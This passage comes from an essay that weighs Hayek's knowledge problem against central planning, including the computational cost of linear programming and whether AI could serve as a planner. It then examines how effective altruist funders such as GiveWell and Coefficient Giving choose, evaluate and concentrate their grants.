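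Computer scientists have since tested part of Hayek's argument. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) compares dividing goods among bidders who all send their messages at once with dividing them among bidders who respond to one another over several rounds. Reaching a nearly efficient division can require exponentially more communication when everyone must report at once. This supports Hayek against a planner who collects information in a single survey, but it is a weaker objection to Lange's proposal, in which the planning board also works in rounds.

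*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) treats Mises's problem as a question in mathematical logic. Its theorem is that no single procedure can decide, for every possible economy, whether some allocation would achieve a chosen goal. This is a limited objection to planning, because a real planner has only one economy to deal with and could settle for a decent answer. The theorem also does not rule out an omniscient planner.

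### The cost of computing a plan

Even if planners had all the facts, they would still have to work out the best plan. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a method for this, now known as linear programming, which finds the most valuable combination of outputs that limited resources allow.

For example, a workshop has 100 planks and 80 hours of labour. A table takes two planks and one hour, and a stool takes one plank and one hour. If a table is worth 3 and a stool is worth 2, the problem is to

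maximise 3t + 2s, subject to 2t + s ≤ 100 and t + s ≤ 80

where t and s are the numbers of tables and stools. The best plan is 20 tables and 60 stools, worth 180. With one more plank the workshop could make 21 tables and 59 stools, worth 181, so an extra plank is worth 1. Mathematicians call this figure a shadow price. Planners can therefore calculate prices for capital goods that nobody trades, provided they know the technology and have already decided what tables and stools are worth.

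Doing this for a whole country is much harder. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long it would take. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, started from the best guarantee he knew of for linear programming, in which the number of arithmetic steps is proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error the planners will tolerate. If m grows in proportion to n, computing time grows like n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times as large takes about 30 billion times as long.

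The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different products. With only a thousand locations, the plan has 12 billion quantities to choose and would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years, to compute. Computing only prices and leaving the rest to firms would not reduce the computation, because nobody knew an easier way to find the prices than finding the whole plan.

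Faster algorithms may shorten this considerably. *Near-Optimal Centerpoints in Polynomial Time in the Ambient Dimension* (2026) gives the running time of the fastest algorithms as n^2.5 times the length of the input, or less. If planners accept an approximate answer, so that the length factor hardly grows, making n a thousand times larger makes the computation take about 32 million times as long, and Shalizi's thousand years becomes one year. This estimate is optimistic because the saving disappears if the length factor grows in proportion to n.

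AI settled a famous question about linear programming on 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for it (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). The number of arithmetic steps such an algorithm takes depends only on the number of variables and constraints, and grows no faster than some fixed power of them. Older methods such as the ellipsoid method may need more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). A month before the release, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) had described the search for a strongly polynomial algorithm as an outstanding open question.

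The discovery doesn't in itself change Shalizi's estimate. His thousand years comes from the number of products. The work grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so going from three correct digits to nine triples it. A strongly polynomial algorithm can also be slow. One that needed n^10 steps would qualify, and for 12 billion quantities it would take more than 10^100 steps. A smaller power of n would shorten the calculation, but an algorithm doesn't have to be strongly polynomial to have a smaller power.

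The computer scientist Paul Cockshott is more optimistic about planning. His *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* cites a Soviet economist's claim that solving the equations for Ukraine's plan would take the world's whole population millions of years, and offers a faster method. If each product needs only a few inputs, a computer can work out the total inputs in time roughly proportional to the number of products. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that this is the easy part, because the calculation adds up what a plan requires after someone has decided how much of everything to make and by which method. In the workshop, it would mean working out that an order for 20 tables and 60 stools takes 100 planks.

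Planners would face other difficulties even with an infinitely fast computer. Factory managers have reasons to lie about how much they can produce. Many goods get cheaper to make in large quantities, which linear programming can't represent, and problems that include this effect are generally far harder to solve. Somebody must also decide how many stools a table is worth, and do the same for every product in the country. Shalizi knew of no good way for planners or voters to do this. He also disliked the market's answer, because it gives the whims of the rich more weight than the needs of the poor.

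Hayek complained that economists who begin with all the knowledge in one place "assume the problem away", and his objection applies to a recent simulation. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computerised planner with simulated markets in artificial economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. On a score where lower is better, the planner averaged 0.10, a simple market 0.31 and a market with extra trading 0.27. But the planner knew exactly which inputs each sector required, the simulated firms did not use this information, and in one representative economy about 41% of the sectors had no firm at all. Fernández Salguero acknowledges that these choices favour the planner and that the result does not establish that planning works better.

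### Andreessen's Hayek

In his manifesto, Andreessen writes that Hayek's knowledge problem "overwhelms any centralized economic system", that all actual information is at the edges, and that the centre "knows nothing". He calls the market economy "a discovery machine", which is close to Hayek's own phrase. Andreessen's other claims go further than Hayek's. Hayek allowed that a group of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he added that choosing the experts is itself a problem. He argued that an economy also depends on other kinds of knowledge.

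Andreessen also asserts that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. Hayek described monopoly as halfway between central planning and competition, with an organised industry doing the planning. If a few companies came to dominate AI, his argument would not justify leaving the decisions to them.

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks Silicon Valley has turned Hayek's ideas into a faith. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, Farrell (2023) calls the manifesto a credo for "the Religion of Progress" and counts 113 uses of "we believe". The title borrows Hayek's phrase for the beliefs of nineteenth-century French thinkers who wanted experts to reorganise society on scientific lines. In *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, Farrell argues that technologists have reversed this religion and now worship markets and AI instead of the state. He adds that free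 inquiry and market-based progress need an open society, which can't be built on having enemies.

Farrell's comparison exposes a tension, although counting professions of faith doesn't refute anything. Andreessen defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", while Hayek argued against people who clamour for "conscious direction". If only competition can discover which technologies are worth having, nobody can know beforehand that more AI, sooner, is worth having. A consistent follower of Hayek would remove obstacles to competition and accept whatever pace resulted, even a slow one if customers and insurers were cautious.

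### Planning inside a market

Hayek's argument applies most directly to one authority running a whole economy. It doesn't follow that all planning fails, because firms in market economies do a great deal of it. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. An employee usually changes departments because a manager says to, not because wages in the two departments changed. Coase answered that using the market has costs, such as finding suppliers and negotiating contracts. A firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

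Shalizi quotes a thought experiment by the economist Herbert Simon, in which a Martian looks at Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. Most of what the Martian sees is green, in America as well as in the Soviet Union. *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), by Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, uses the planning inside firms to argue for socialism, pointing out that Walmart already plans on the scale of a national economy. But Walmart has help that a planner for the whole economy would lack: it buys from outside suppliers at market prices, sells to customers who can shop elsewhere, and can see from its accounts whether its plans are working.

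A foundation buying mosquito nets is in much the same position as Walmart buying them. Both face a market price and hire staff who could work elsewhere. But the people who receive the foundation's nets don't pay for them, so its donors need some way other than sales to learn whether they chose well.

Regulators also act inside a price system. Shalizi exempts intervention in existing markets from his critique and notes that central banks are planning bodies too, since they set certain prices. Hayek's argument is still relevant to how a safety rule for AI models should be written. Experts can gather knowledge of how models tend to fail, which is largely scientific, but how one hospital uses a model and how a delay would harm its patients is knowledge of time and place. This is a reason to prefer rules that specify a result and let companies decide how to achieve it, but it doesn't settle whether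 there should be a rule.

### Evidence from command economies

The division of Germany after 1945 came unusually close to a randomized experiment on economic systems. East Germany had a command economy for four decades, while West Germany had a market economy with a large welfare state. Incomes in the two regions had been similar before the war. According to the German government, output per person in the east was 43% of the western level at reunification in 1990 and 75% by 2018.

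Planning didn't cause the whole gap. The Soviet Union dismantled much of East Germany's industry as reparations, while West Germany received American aid. Close to three million people, many of them young and skilled, left the east before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. The economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in 2020 that the regions already differed before 1945, for example in the size of the working class. In 1990 eastern industry was collapsing, partly because monetary union had suddenly made its goods too expensive, so the 43% understates what the planned economy had achieved. These factors don't so easily explain the Trabant, East Germany's most common car. It still had a two-stroke engine in the late 1980s. Buyers often waited more than ten years for one, and no rival carmaker could enter the market to sell them something better.

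Korea shows a much larger difference. The north had most of the peninsula's heavy industry at partition in 1945, yet the Bank of Korea estimated that in 2023 North Korea's income per person was about a thirtieth of South Korea's. North Korea is also a dictatorship that spends heavily on its army and trades little with the world. During South Korea's decades of rapid growth, its government also intervened in markets by writing five-year plans, controlling the banks and steering cheap credit to chosen exporters. Those exporters had to sell abroad at world prices, so officials could see which ones were failing.

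Between 1978 and 1984, China replaced collective farming with contracts that let households keep or sell what they grew beyond a quota. The economist Justin Lin attributed about half the growth in crop output in those years to this reform. The reform gave households both a stronger incentive to work and more freedom to use what they knew about their land, so Lin's figure is evidence against command farming but doesn't show how much of the growth came from incentives and how much from knowledge.

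Command economies did have successes. The Soviet Union industrialised quickly, though with terrible human suffering, and by American estimates its economy was still growing at 5% or more a year in the 1950s. By the early 1980s growth had slowed to about 2%. One common explanation is that planners could move peasants into factories and copy foreign steel mills, but had trouble finding new sources of growth once those gains ran out. That would fit Hayek's claim that competition matters most for discovering what nobody yet knows.

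The record is strong evidence against command economies. It provides little evidence about private foundations or safety regulators, since West Germany and South Korea had both.

### AI as a possible planner

Hayek's argument depends on limits to what a central office can learn and process, and AI may loosen those limits. In 2016 Jack Ma, a founder of the online retailer Alibaba, predicted that big data would make a planned economy possible. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes a more careful case, based on who makes decisions in firms. It argues that AI can turn tacit local knowledge into an asset that headquarters can own, and can help headquarters process more of it.

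At a workshop in September 2025, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson went through the model step by step. It has a local entrepreneur and a headquarters, which could be the manager of a café and the chain it belongs to. The café is a physical asset, the manager's knowledge of how to run it is an information asset, and neither is any use without the other. Both sides decide how much effort to invest, and no contract can specify that effort. Afterwards they bargain over the proceeds, and whoever owns both assets gets a better deal because she could go it alone. The manager therefore increases her effort until

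c′ = ½V′ + ½g′ if she owns both assets, or

c′ = ½V′ if she does not

where c′ is the cost of a little more effort, V′ is what that effort adds to the joint proceeds, and g′ is what it would add to her earnings alone.

As long as the knowledge stays in the manager's head, headquarters cannot own both the knowledge and the café. Giving headquarters the café would weaken the manager's incentive without strengthening that of headquarters, so the manager should own it. If AI can record what she knows, headquarters can own both, which is better when its effort matters more than hers. In a chain with many cafés, headquarters can handle knowledge from only a limited number of them. As AI raises that number, more decisions move to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

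There is good evidence that AI can capture some tacit knowledge. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom got an AI assistant trained on past conversations. The assistant raised the number of problems its users resolved per hour by about 15%. Less experienced workers gained the most, apparently because the assistant passed on what the best workers did. The evidence that AI is centralising the economy is much weaker. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson cite rising concentration in retail, finance and utilities, but retail chains were displacing independent shops long before modern AI.

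Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, thinks AI could push towards decentralisation instead. Headquarters has tacit knowledge too, for instance about marketing and supply chains, and AI could give an independent restaurant owner the same skills. He expects AI tools to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did, though he notes that this depends on competition and regulation. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of the firm. The objection is fair, because a chain that centralises its decisions still pays market prices for its coffee beans and can still go bankrupt.

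In *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023), the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argue that supporters of technosocialism, the idea that computers can replace markets, mistake the knowledge problem for a shortage of data or computing power. In their view, the relevant knowledge exists only through people buying, selling and risking their own property. An AI could analyze every past purchase and still be unable to determine what people would give up for a product no one has offered them yet.

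This may underrate what AI could do. A planner with good models could estimate the demand for many new products and run trials where it was unsure, as large retailers already do. But it would have to run many trials at once, let people back ideas that its own models rated poorly, and close down failures, including its own. The better it did this, the more its economy would resemble a market. Shalizi found something similar when he considered splitting the planning calculation among many processors, since each processor came to look very much like a firm. Firms and customers would also be using AI, which would make the economy harder to predict.

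Accelerationists want AI to become as capable as possible, as soon as possible, but their argument against central planning relies on planners being unable to gather some knowledge. If AI makes that knowledge easier to gather, accelerationists will need other reasons to oppose central control, such as the danger of giving anyone that much power.

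## How effective altruists decide where money should go

### The case for redistribution

A market measures how much people want something by what they will pay for it, which depends on how much money they have. Suppose a mother living on $700 a year would pay $7 for malaria medicine, and someone living on $70,000 a year would pay $50 for a skin cream. A factory that can make either will make the cream, even though $7 is 1% of the mother's yearly income and $50 is less than 0.1% of the other buyer's.

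If each doubling of income adds about the same amount of wellbeing, as surveys of life satisfaction suggest, then wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income:

W = ln(y), so one more dollar adds about 1/y

Here W is wellbeing and y is yearly income. A dollar adds 1/700 to the mother's wellbeing and 1/70,000 to the richer person's, so it does 100 times as much for her. The ratio depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If it fell only with the square root of income, the ratio would be 10, and if it fell with income to the power 1.5, the ratio would be 1,000.

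When comparing grants, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, estimates that a policy raising average Americans' incomes must add $100 of income for every dollar spent to match giving that dollar to poor households through the charity GiveDirectly. GiveWell thought the best health programmes that still needed money were 5 to 15 times better than giving cash. Coefficient therefore looked for grants worth roughly 1,000 times their cost.

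Some groups have no purchasing power. In the Clearer Thinking podcast discussion *Critiquing Effective Altruism* (2022), the physicist Michael Nielsen said that some of his venture capitalist friends wonder why effective altruists don't start companies instead. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, agreed that companies such as Amazon do a lot of good by making things cheaper. But she thought effective altruism had moved towards helping those who cannot be customers, such as farm animals and people not yet born. Cattle depend on people to spend money on their behalf, as some buyers of plant-based burgers may do.

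Accelerationists can reply that growth has historically done far more for the poor than gifts have, and they are right. By the World Bank's count, nearly 800 million people in China left extreme poverty over four decades, and charity had little to do with it. Some effective altruists agree, including Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead, who argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020 that research and advocacy for growth in poor countries probably do more good than the health programmes GiveWell recommends. But donors need something specific to buy, such as mosquito nets, which have a known price. Nobody can say whether a grant in 1975 would have brought China's reforms forward at all.

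### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually begin by comparing whole problems, such as malaria or factory farming, before they look at particular charities. They ask how much good it would do to solve the problem (importance), how much of it extra effort would solve (tractability) and how little money it already receives (neglectedness). If they define these carefully, the product is the good done per dollar:

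good per dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more money) × (% more money per dollar)

Suppose solving a problem completely is worth 1,000,000 years of healthy life. The world spends $10 million on it, and doubling that spending would solve 10% of the problem. Another $1 million is a 10% increase, so it would solve about 1% of the problem and buy about 10,000 healthy years at $100 each. If the world already spent $100 million and doubling that would still solve 10%, the same $1 million would be only a 1% increase and would buy about 1,000 healthy years at $1,000 each.

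The formula is true by definition, since the middle terms cancel out. It is useful because people can often make a reasonable guess at each factor when they cannot guess the total. But the errors also multiply, so if all three guesses are twice as high as they should be, the answer is eight times too high. Neglect can also be a bad sign, because others may have ignored a problem after finding that nothing works.

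### Cost-effectiveness models

Once they have chosen a problem, effective altruists compare programmes in more detail. GiveWell (2017) explains why a charity's own figures are rarely enough. The campaign Nothing But Nets told donors that a $10 mosquito net can save a life, so $100 would save ten. But most people who sleep under a net would have survived without it, and a useful estimate has to count only those who would have died.

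GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* estimates that saving a life in Nigeria costs about $3,000 through a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs during the rainy season. Each monthly treatment costs $1.37 and the average child receives 4.4, so treating a child costs about $6. Around 70% of malaria deaths occur in the rainy season, and the drugs prevent 46% of those, or about 32% of the year's total.

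At $6 per child, $3,000 covers about 500 children. To save one life among them, the programme needs to operate where malaria would otherwise kill about six in every thousand children a year. If malaria would kill only three in every thousand, saving a life costs $6,000. GiveWell makes further adjustments, including one for the chance that a donation replaces money another funder would have spent.

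It is harder to compare programmes that do different kinds of good, such as saving lives and raising incomes. Coefficient Giving once revised how it converted GiveWell's units into its own, which made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better even though the programmes hadn't changed.

### Hits and worldviews

Open Philanthropy also made grants that it expected to fail. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, called this "hits-based giving". He thought a few enormous successes might account for most of the good that philanthropists do, just as they account for most of the profits in venture capital. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries.

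Suppose a $1 million research grant has a 5% chance of saving 10,000 lives. On average, it saves 500 lives at $2,000 each, which is better than a reliable programme that saves a life for $5,000. If the chance is only 1%, the research costs $10,000 per life and the reliable programme is better. The decision depends on telling a 5% chance from a 1% chance, which people are not good at, and estimates about the far future are even less reliable.

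A funder that strictly maximized expected value would put everything into the best cause until further money did less good there than in the next best. Karnofsky instead proposed "worldview diversification", setting aside a substantial amount for each set of beliefs the funder finds plausible. Suppose a dollar spent on chickens does 1,000 units of good if chickens matter morally, and a dollar spent on people does 10. Even a 10% chance that chickens matter gives an expected 100 units, so a funder maximizing expected value would spend every dollar on chickens. Diversification keeps some money for people, so the whole budget doesn't depend on one doubtful assumption. The funder's staff still have to decide, without a formula, how much each worldview gets.

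Cotra told Clearer Thinking that she found far fewer calculations at Open Philanthropy than she had expected. Staff used simple ones to choose causes, noting for example that farm animals vastly outnumber people and may be cheap to help. They judged individual grants much as a venture capitalist would, mostly by asking whether the applicant was qualified, understood the problem and could manage a team. She said the foundation had strong views about which causes to fund and funded almost nothing else, but left daily decisions to the groups it supported. EA therefore looks most like planning when funders choose the causes.

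### What the money has bought

According to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026 and expected its grants to save about 86,000 lives. That is about $5,000 per life. The true cost should be lower, because some of the money went to programmes with other aims, such as reducing anaemia, which the count of lives leaves out. *Want to help save the most lives possible?*, a guide for donors, gives GiveWell's range as $3,500 to $5,500. GiveWell (2026) expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026 and at least $2.5 billion for malaria from 2027 to 2032.

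All of these numbers are forecasts. GiveWell has recently begun to check old forecasts in reviews it calls lookbacks, including those in *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* and *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026). The table shows five programmes it has re-examined.

| Programme | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | What GiveWell learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: small payments to parents who have children vaccinated, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths prevented | 7,900 | Cost per child was about $20, not $40 |
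| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths prevented | 450 | Fewer children lacked vitamin A, and more would have received it anyway |
| Against Malaria Foundation: nets, Democratic Republic of Congo | Child deaths cut by about 25% | About the same | Survey data from areas that got nets at different times fitted the forecast |
| Results for Development: help with supplying a pneumonia drug, Tanzania | Larger supply | Stocked by about 90% of clinics, up from 50% | Supplies of other medicines also rose, but more slowly |
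| Evidence Action: chlorine for drinking water, Uganda and Malawi | 5 million users | 2 million | The charity's own monitoring had missed many people who didn't use it |

Simple division puts the cost per death prevented at about $2,200 for the vaccination grant, where GiveWell expected $4,000, and about $12,000 for the vitamin A grant, where it expected $2,500. An estimate that can be wrong by a factor of two to five is accurate enough to reject a programme costing $100,000 per life saved, but not to rank two programmes at $4,000 and $5,000. Alex Cohen, who leads the reviews, called the estimates "pretty noisy" and recalled that the vaccination programme had barely seemed good enough to fund.

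The later estimates, including the figure of 7,900 children, also come from models rather than counts. GiveWell is assessing its own work, though it does publish its mistakes. Twelve days after releasing the first reviews, it found an error that had made it underestimate the vaccination programme's effect by almost half. In GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, staff who had set out to find flaws in their own models reported that they had underestimated how many people would get nets without the campaigns they fund. Correcting this cut the campaigns' estimated cost-effectiveness by 20–25%.

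### The programme GiveWell stopped funding

In January 2022 GiveWell recommended about $65 million for Evidence Action's chlorine dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. A dispenser stands beside a well or spring, and people turn a dial to add chlorine to the water they collect. GiveWell's *Lookback* reported that Evidence Action was maintaining about 53,000 dispensers at the end of 2023, slightly more than planned, but fewer people were using them than GiveWell had expected.

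A separate study in Kenya then found much less chlorine in people's water than Evidence Action had reported. According to GiveWell's *Following the Data on Dispensers for Safe Water*, an independent survey that GiveWell paid for in Uganda and Malawi found only about 2 million users. In early 2026, GiveWell announced that it would not renew its support in those two countries.

Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* explains how the charity misled itself. To save money, it had its own staff collect data and local volunteers list households. The lists favoured people who already used the dispensers, and the staff wanted the programme to succeed. About 30% of the dispensers in the survey had no chlorine, and many families with a full one nearby didn't use it. In Malawi, each healthy year cost $1,061, above the charity's limit of $690, so it is closing the programme there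 over 24 months. It is keeping just over half of its operation in Uganda, where the cost is $618. Hundreds of thousands of people who use the dispensers will lose them.

This is fairly good evidence for the critics of planning. A company selling chlorine would have noticed within weeks that most households weren't buying it, while GiveWell took about four years to find out and act. But GiveWell did act, even though the programme was still doing some good. Sales would also have been a poor guide to what the chlorine was worth, since a family living on $700 a year may not buy it even if it could save a child's life.

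### Giving cash

Cash transfers require much less knowledge from the donor, who has to find poor people but not work out what they need. Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The economists Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer, Edward Miguel, Paul Niehaus and Michael Walker randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive money. They also varied the share of villages receiving money across areas to measure the effect on neighbours.

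In 2022 they reported that each dollar of transfers had raised local economic output by about $2.50. Recipients spent much of the money at nearby shops and businesses, whose owners and workers then had more to spend. People who had received nothing also became better off, and prices rose by only about 0.1% on average, apparently because local businesses could serve more customers. This effect could be smaller in an economy running at full capacity, or where a government taxed the same area to pay for the transfers. The $2.50 figure doesn't measure wellbeing directly, but in 2025 Walker and colleagues reported that the transfers had cut infant deaths by nearly half.

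According to GiveDirectly (2024), GiveWell now rates GiveDirectly's cash programme three to four times more cost-effective than before. This narrows the advantage of programmes that experts choose. GiveWell still compares other programmes with its old estimate of cash. The vaccination grant was about 25 times better than cash on that estimate, but is only about seven times better on the new one. The vitamin A programme was 2 to 11 times better on the old estimate, depending on the Nigerian state, so cash might have done more good in the states where the programme scored lowest.

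Most of GiveWell's money goes to things that someone other than the recipients has chosen. Defenders of EA often cite cash transfers as proof that it trusts people to choose for themselves, but GiveWell has used GiveDirectly, a cash-transfer charity, only as a benchmark and has not directed money to it since 2015. GiveWell has reasons to prefer health programmes, since the children they protect have no control over the family budget, and a vaccinated child is less likely to infect the neighbours.

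### Planners and searchers

Before EA existed, the economist William Easterly made the best-known criticism of aid as a form of planning. In *The White Man's Burden* (2006) he contrasted planners, who set grand goals from above and rarely find out whether anyone benefited, with searchers, who look for something that works and answer to the people they serve. He pointed out that publishers had delivered nine million copies of a Harry Potter book to American and British readers in a single day in 2005, while donors had spent $2.3 trillion on aid over five decades without getting 12-cent malaria medicine to many of the children who needed it.

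Easterly admired a programme in Malawi that sold mosquito nets to mothers at clinics for 50 cents and let the nurses keep a few cents from each sale. He thought charging a little would get nets to the people who would use them. Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas tested this idea in Kenya by randomly varying the price among clinics. In 2010 they reported that raising the price from zero to 60 cents cut the share of women taking a net by 60 percentage points. They also found that women who paid were no more likely to use their nets than women who got them free, so in this case the price mostly excluded people who would have benefited.

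Cohen and Dupas were searching in Easterly's sense, and much of GiveWell's work also fits his description. For a recent round of vaccination grants, GiveWell considered more than 100 proposals and funded 11 programmes, each run by a different organisation, to see which approaches work best. It sets no global target and drops programmes that disappoint. But it fails part of Easterly's test because it answers to donors. A mother in Malawi who dislikes the dispensers can ignore them, but she can't move the money to something she would rather have.

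### Legibility and local knowledge

One of Torenberg's criticisms of EA is that it insists on making everything "legible", meaning visible and measurable to an outsider. The term comes from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of how governments simplify a society to manage it and so lose sight of how it works. Torenberg also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The dispensers are a fair example, since installations were easy to count and met their target, but far fewer people were drinking treated water than the charity believed.

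Evidence Action had measured chlorine use badly, and only better measurement revealed how few people used it, so measuring was not necessarily the mistake. GiveWell's staff have also begun to look beyond their spreadsheets. For the review of nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo, they hired a survey firm to visit places where distribution had gone wrong. GiveWell heard that some people had used nets to make log rafts and that some distributors had favoured their friends. Cohen said that AI had made it practical to process the interviews, so some of the local knowledge that Hayek thought a distant office would miss may be getting easier to collect.

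Torenberg recommends giving locally because a donor can see what happens nearby, and he describes this as Hayek's theory of markets "applied to philanthropy". It is good advice for choosing between two similar charities. But if a donor on $70,000 a year gives to neighbours with about the same income, local knowledge would have to make the gift 100 times more useful to match giving cash to someone on $700, and it seldom will. Hayek's argument is better suited to deciding who should spend the money in a poor village, where it implies that the residents should, rather than a foundation or an outside donor.

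Torenberg praises EA for evaluating charities the way an investor evaluates companies, and credits it with saving 200,000 lives. But he doubts that the same method works for larger, less measurable questions.

### Funding Newton in the 1660s

Nielsen doubts that the method could ever find the most important work. He asked Clearer Thinking's listeners to imagine an effective altruist in the 1660s deciding whether to fund Isaac Newton, whom he described as a theologian, astrologer and alchemist. Newton had "no legible project at all", yet he was laying the foundations of modern science and, in Nielsen's view, of the Industrial Revolution. An expected value calculation requires a list of possible outcomes, and nobody could have listed these. Alan Turing arrived at the theory of computation while working on a problem in mathematical logic. No forecast of the benefits of CERN, the European physics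 laboratory, would have included the World Wide Web.

Nielsen concludes that many people should follow their own hunches. Most will be wrong, and the typical project may be worse than one an expert would choose, but a few extraordinary successes can make up for the failures. Suppose each of 100 independent donors has a 2% chance of backing a breakthrough that everyone else would miss. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If all 100 follow the same adviser, their combined chance is only that one adviser's chance of picking a breakthrough.

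Cotra agreed that hardly any of history's most influential work came from someone calculating its expected value. But she wanted to know what a funder should do differently, and Nielsen, who has never been a funder, had no rule to offer. Hunches also seem wiser in hindsight than they were, because people remember Newton's and forget those of the alchemists who found nothing.

Newton's career supports Nielsen only in part. No investor backed him, and it is hard to see what an investor could have sold. Trinity College, Cambridge, supported him from its endowment without asking for a forecast. It made him a scholar in 1664 and a fellow in 1667. Isaac Barrow, the university's professor of mathematics and a member of the same college, could judge work that a distant donor could not. He saw how good Newton was, and Newton succeeded him in 1669, at the age of 26. This suggests giving money to people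 who know a field well and letting them back talent without a detailed plan. It supports spreading decisions out, but not leaving basic science to the market.

### How concentrated EA funding is

GiveWell had more than 35,000 donors in its 2025 accounting year, but its researchers largely decided where the money went, because about 95% of it came without a donor's instruction to fund one particular charity. Individuals and family foundations provided 84% of the money raised, and Coefficient Giving, historically GiveWell's largest donor, provided 16%. GiveWell supported 67 organisations that year, up from 34 the year before, and the share of money going to its four top charities fell from 76% to 29%.

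Coefficient depends far more on a single fortune. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it grew out of their foundation. It has directed over $4 billion since 2014, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. It also supports groups that raise money from other people, and has made more than 60 grants, worth over $30 million, through a fund for effective giving and careers. Some smaller donors therefore come to the movement through organisations that Coefficient helped to build.

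These sums are a tiny share of all charitable giving. Americans gave about $590 billion in 2024, and GiveWell's $427 million is less than a thousandth of that. A malaria charity that GiveWell rejects can still seek money from governments, the Global Fund and the Gates Foundation, but AI safety researchers have had far fewer options because Open Philanthropy supplied most of the field's philanthropic money for years.

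Nielsen had met people who knew EA funders would pay for one project but believed they would do more good with another. Cotra conceded that Open Philanthropy provided an "uncomfortably large fraction" of the funding in its world. She compared its applicants to founders in a market with very few venture capitalists, and thought more funders with different views would help. In her view, this arrangement arose because a couple of very rich people each decided whom to trust with their money and those advisers hired others, not because effective altruists chose it together.

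Donors give voluntarily and anyone may ignore their advice, but that is little comfort to someone whose project has no other possible backer.

### Spreading the decisions

One remedy is regranting, in which a funder gives budgets to many people who know a field and lets each of them make grants without its approval. Manifund, a small charitable platform, works this way. A regranter may know that a graduate student has a good idea and needs $10,000 this month, something a foundation's head office tends not to know. However, the funder still picks the regranters and may pick people who think alike.

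Impact certificates let investors bet on charitable projects. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace tried a simple version in 2015. In a fuller version, someone who wants to do a project sells certificates in it to investors, and if the project succeeds, a foundation later buys them at a price that reflects the good the project did. Suppose a project costs $10,000 and an investor sees a 20% chance that a foundation will pay $80,000 for the certificates. They are worth $16,000 on average, so she pays for the project, even if every foundation turned it down at the start.

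Investors then do the forecasting, and foundations only have to recognise success after the fact, which is easier. But the market still depends on a few rich buyers and their idea of what is good. It would have served Newton badly, because the largest effects of his *Principia*, published in 1687, came much later. It can also reward recklessness, because an investor in a project that might do great harm can lose only what she paid. A foundation can reduce this risk by refusing to reward projects that were dangerous from the start, even if they turned out well.

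### Paying for growth

Coefficient Giving now funds some of what accelerationists want. Its *Abundance & Growth* describes a fund that supports policies to make clean-energy infrastructure easier to build, reforms to clinical trials, more capable government and the "progress studies" movement, which investigates what makes societies advance. The fund began in 2025 with plans to spend at least $120 million over three years. Longterm Wiki records an early grant of $1.1 million to Convergent Research, which sets up temporary research organisations to build tools and datasets that benefit everyone but that universities and companies have little reason to produce.

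The rule that favours giving to the poor sets a high bar for this kind of work. A $1 million campaign to speed up building in the United States would have to add about $100 million to the incomes of average Americans to match cash transfers, and about $1 billion to reach Coefficient's bar of 1,000. A 1% chance of a reform worth $100 billion would meet that bar, in an economy that produces around $30 trillion a year. The 1% is a guess, and the fund's staff have no reviews of past grants yet to check it against.

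## Competition as evolution: what selection rewards

A foundation has to guess in advance which projects deserve money. Evolution needs no such guesses, and the founders of e/acc compare capitalism to it when they call capitalism a form of intelligence. Capital builds up in successful firms much as the fastest-reproducing organisms fill a habitat. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* adds that "maintaining variance is key to maintaining adaptability", so a regulator who narrows what firms may try will slow progress. A footnote extends the idea to governments. Small "network states" with different rules would compete for members and capital, and the founders expect several good forms of government to emerge.

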